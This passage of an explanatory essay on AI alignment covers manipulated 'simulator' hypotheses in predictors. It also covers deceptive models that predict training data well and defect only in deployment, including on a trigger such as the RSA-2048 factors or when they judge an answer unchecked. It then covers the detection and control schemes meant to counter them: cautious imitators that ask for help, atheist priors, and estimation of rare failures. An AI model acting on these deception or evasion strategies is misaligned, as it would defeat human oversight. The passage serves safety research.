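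Finnveden replied that different universal priors give different predictions, so they cannot all be optimal. If an optimal model has the lowest possible loss on every input it actually receives, a manipulated hypothesis stops being optimal as soon as it deviates. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot steer anyone, because any change to an answer would make it wrong. He thinks the real difficulty is that developers cannot tell whether a model is optimal, since agents inside a hypothesis can predict the training and validation data well and sacrifice accuracy only when the model is in use.

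He therefore classed the problem as one of inner alignment, which concerns what a model has learned, rather than a fault in the objective. A commenter argued for the same view more briefly. With infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not manipulated, whatever programming language it uses. The worry is that manipulated hypotheses take control after a finite amount of data, after which behavior in the infinite limit no longer matters.

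Another reader objected that nobody can tell from the inside whether they are in a simulation. Finnveden agreed that even unlimited data might not distinguish the real world from an identical simulation. But he said that only simulators who intervene matter here, and unlimited data from the same distribution would expose them because it would include their interventions. He added that nobody can guarantee such data in practice.

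The missing data are a serious problem because simulators may intervene only in a decision that settles who controls the future, in which case the first evidence of their intervention would come after the harm. If they instead intervened in one decision in a thousand, a few thousand observed decisions would probably reveal them.

What "the same distribution" means for a language model is also unclear, since its training text is tiny compared with all the prompts people could write. Finnveden considered using a universal prior to define the rest of the distribution, but that would bring back the manipulated hypotheses. He preferred a definition based on quantum physics. It starts at some moment in the past, follows every history that chance could have produced from there, and keeps those in which someone had trained the same model on the same text by 2020. The text that developers in those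 histories did not use for training then defines the correct distribution.

He called this definition contrived, and it does not settle how to treat rare prompts. Hardly any of those worlds would contain, in 2020, a question that included the factors of RSA-2048, and the few that did might be very strange. Another commenter concluded that Finnveden's claim was technically true but that "prediction is the whole inner alignment problem". If developers could predict well enough how a model would behave in use, they could penalise its future deviations during training.

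### The cost of asking only ordinary questions

People can often answer ordinary questions by other means, which makes a predictor's answers easy to check but less valuable. The research that alignment proposals would use a predictor to produce is valuable partly because nobody has done it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when the model predicts what people would do in an imagined situation, users cannot compare its answer with what those people really did. A deceptive model could therefore give almost any answer.

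Mixing in questions with known answers would help only a little. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might recognise the checks, or deceive anyway on the chance that a particular answer goes unchecked, and one unchecked answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Users can also check whether a predicted world develops in a way that fits what they know of the real one, but this standard is vague.

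*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about making AI agents pursue their goals less strongly, an approach it associates with Taylor's work. The paper predicts that this would significantly reduce performance, because the restriction applies to all of an agent's planning, and that it probably would not be cost-effective. The comparison with predictors is loose, since a predictor's user can choose her questions one by one. If she accepts only conditions with a probability of at least 1%, she can still get forecasts, drafts and modest steps in research, but not Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000.

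### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

Each manipulated hypothesis described so far disagrees with the intended one when it deviates, and a predictor could detect that disagreement. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use such disagreement in a system that learns to imitate a person and prompts the person to act whenever its leading models of the person disagree.

The system keeps a set of models with enough posterior weight to take seriously. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives each 50%, the system does A with probability 50%, does B with probability 40%, and asks for help with probability 10%. If one model gives A 99% and B 1%, and the other gives the reverse, it asks 98% of the time. A manipulated model can make the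 system ask for help more often, but as long as the true model is in the set, it cannot make the system take an action with higher probability than the true model assigns.

With a suitable setting, the true model stays in the set forever with high probability, and requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with an assistant that learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. The assistant started with about half a million models of the person it was imitating. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

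The theoretical bound is far less encouraging. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. For this example, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight, and in general it grows with roughly the fourth power of one over the true model's prior weight. The proof also assumes that one of the models is exactly right.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced this work, Paul Christiano described a case in which the system would have to ask for help a very large number of times. There are N decisions and N models, one of which is correct. On one unknown decision, all the bad models give the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one bad model differs from the correct answer. The system can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to ask every time. Christiano thought the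 prior weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would make N impossibly large.

Michael Cohen accepted the example but found it unrealistic, arguing that most wrong models make mistakes immediately. If the first observation were the paragraph he was writing, he expected at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth to predict something else. As long as each observation eliminates a large share of the wrong models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of N. Eventually only the correct model and those that deviate on purpose remain, and the number of questions needed then depends on their relative weights.

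Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a system that makes this dependence explicit. The sketch assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, that all manipulated hypotheses together have at most ε, and that every hypothesis gives a definite answer to a yes-or-no question. The system first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It then answers only if the remaining hypotheses agree, or if those on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, and otherwise asks a person. When the margin exceeds ε, removing all the manipulated hypotheses could not change the answer.

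Each request at first removes about half of the remaining weight, and later ones remove at least one hypothesis each. The total number of requests is therefore at most of the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a million and δ one in a billion, the method needs roughly a thousand questions, which is feasible. The ratio ε/δ is an upper limit on the odds of the manipulated hypotheses against the intended one, so people who disagree about the prior weights will also disagree about how many questions the method needs. If simulators outweigh the real world by a trillion to one, it may need about a trillion. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which is over 10³⁰.

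He also worried that efficient learning methods may run only one hypothesis most of the time, so running them all could increase the computation proportionally. He thought it may also be unsafe for an AI to stop and wait, especially if all the trustworthy systems stop at once.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator changes the weights of its models only when the person acts, and treats everything else it observes as given. An improbable observation therefore doesn't amplify any hypothesis, much as if someone had set the observation by intervention. A predictor of documents cannot directly use this advantage, which their paper does not emphasise, because the documents are what it has to predict. Nobody can supply the true contents of a textbook from the year 4000, either. When leading hypotheses disagree about such a book, the predictor can only decline to answer, which is still useful as a warning.

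Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning models against a cautious imitator of this kind instead of an ordinary predictor. With high probability, an action that the trusted people would never take would then stay impossible for the model. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of leading hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

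*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test. An agent acts alone in situations close to ones where a human mentor has advised it, and asks for help in all others. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, with a difference that shrinks towards zero over time. However, closeness is a form of resemblance, and a prompt with the right factors of RSA-2048 is, by most measures, close to a prompt with the wrong ones.

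### Removing simulators from consideration

Developers could try to prevent a predictor from considering simulators. A predictor that only models what a fixed physical camera would record would meet this goal, but rewarding good predictions is not enough to produce one.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the more general predictor to be simpler than the predictor with a fixed camera, which needs a rule to exclude simulated cameras. That puts the fixed-camera predictor at a disadvantage if training favours simple models. A deceptive model might be simpler still, because it could work out what to predict from its own interest in passing the tests. They still think predictors are easier to align than most systems. Once a model has a good picture of the world, "predict the next token" takes little more to specify than the simplest long-term goal of its own, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes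 a great deal.

One suggestion is to make the real data collection as simple as possible, so that a correct description of it is short. Another is to train a separate model of the camera, with a strong preference for fast computation. This model would be less likely to learn to search through every possible data stream, because such a search is slow.

For a predictor with an explicit prior, developers could instead exclude simulation hypotheses from the start, an idea Kosoy has called an "atheist prior". This is easy when the list of hypotheses is short. But the Solomonoff prior contains every program, and no general procedure can decide which programs will eventually produce simulators. A trained network may not have an explicit list of hypotheses that developers could edit.

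In her exchange with Christiano, Kosoy proposed a prior that would remove the simulators' main advantage without identifying them. The prior still favors universes with simple laws, but a randomly wired machine, possibly with a very large number of internal states, turns events in the universe into data. Simulators gain weight by making their data easy to locate with a simple rule. Because this prior penalizes complicated rules only lightly, a simple rule adds much less weight. Christiano feared that an attacker would find whatever gap remained. Kosoy thought that most gaps would affect the true hypothesis and the simulators in similar ways.

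Making an AI assume that it is not in a simulation may also make it believe something false. Finnveden's critic called such an AI defective and proposed that developers should not make an AI assume anything they think might be false. Finnveden answered that an AI gives up little by acting as if its world is real, because most simulations are probably short and so little is at stake if we are in one.

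Finnveden also distinguished the opinions an AI expresses from what it is predicting. An AI that perfectly imitated him would say that he might be in a simulation, since he believes this, but it would still be predicting the real Finnveden. This suggests that a predictor could discuss simulations sensibly without letting simulators decide what it predicts.

Neither a fixed camera nor an atheist prior removes the threat of a hostile AI in the predicted world. They also leave in place the altered models described by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, which don't require simulators.

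### Inspecting the predictor's internals

Developers might be able to find a dangerous mechanism by analyzing a network, even if the inputs that trigger it are too rare to find by testing. In a simplified example from the Alignment Research Center, a network behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that an input triggers the catastrophic behavior is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to detect by sampling.

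The estimates do not have to be very accurate. A harmless model almost never produces a complex catastrophic plan by accident, but a deceptive one produces it whenever it wrongly decides that it is time to act. Even if such mistakes are too rare to appear in tests, they could raise the estimated probability of the plan well above a harmless model's.

The methods are at an early stage, and had not yet beaten existing sampling techniques in the Alignment Research Center's experiments when it published the proposal. One of its approaches estimates the distribution of a network's internal activity layer by layer, and can lose information about where a value came from. For example, if a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the results match, they always do, but the method estimates the chance of a match at 50%.

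Hubinger and colleagues hope for tools that, besides checking a predictor's cameras, could directly change its picture of the world. A user could then specify that no other AIs exist, instead of describing improbable events that would make them less likely. This would avoid the surprise that those events would add.

Estimating rare failures also requires a distribution of inputs, so the original difficulty remains. If the predictor will receive an input that its developers cannot foresee, their distribution may give that input almost no probability. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use whatever information the model contains about its future inputs. In the RSA-2048 example, the developers would have to find the part of the network that multiplies two numbers from the prompt and compares the result with the challenge, because guessing more numbers would be useless.
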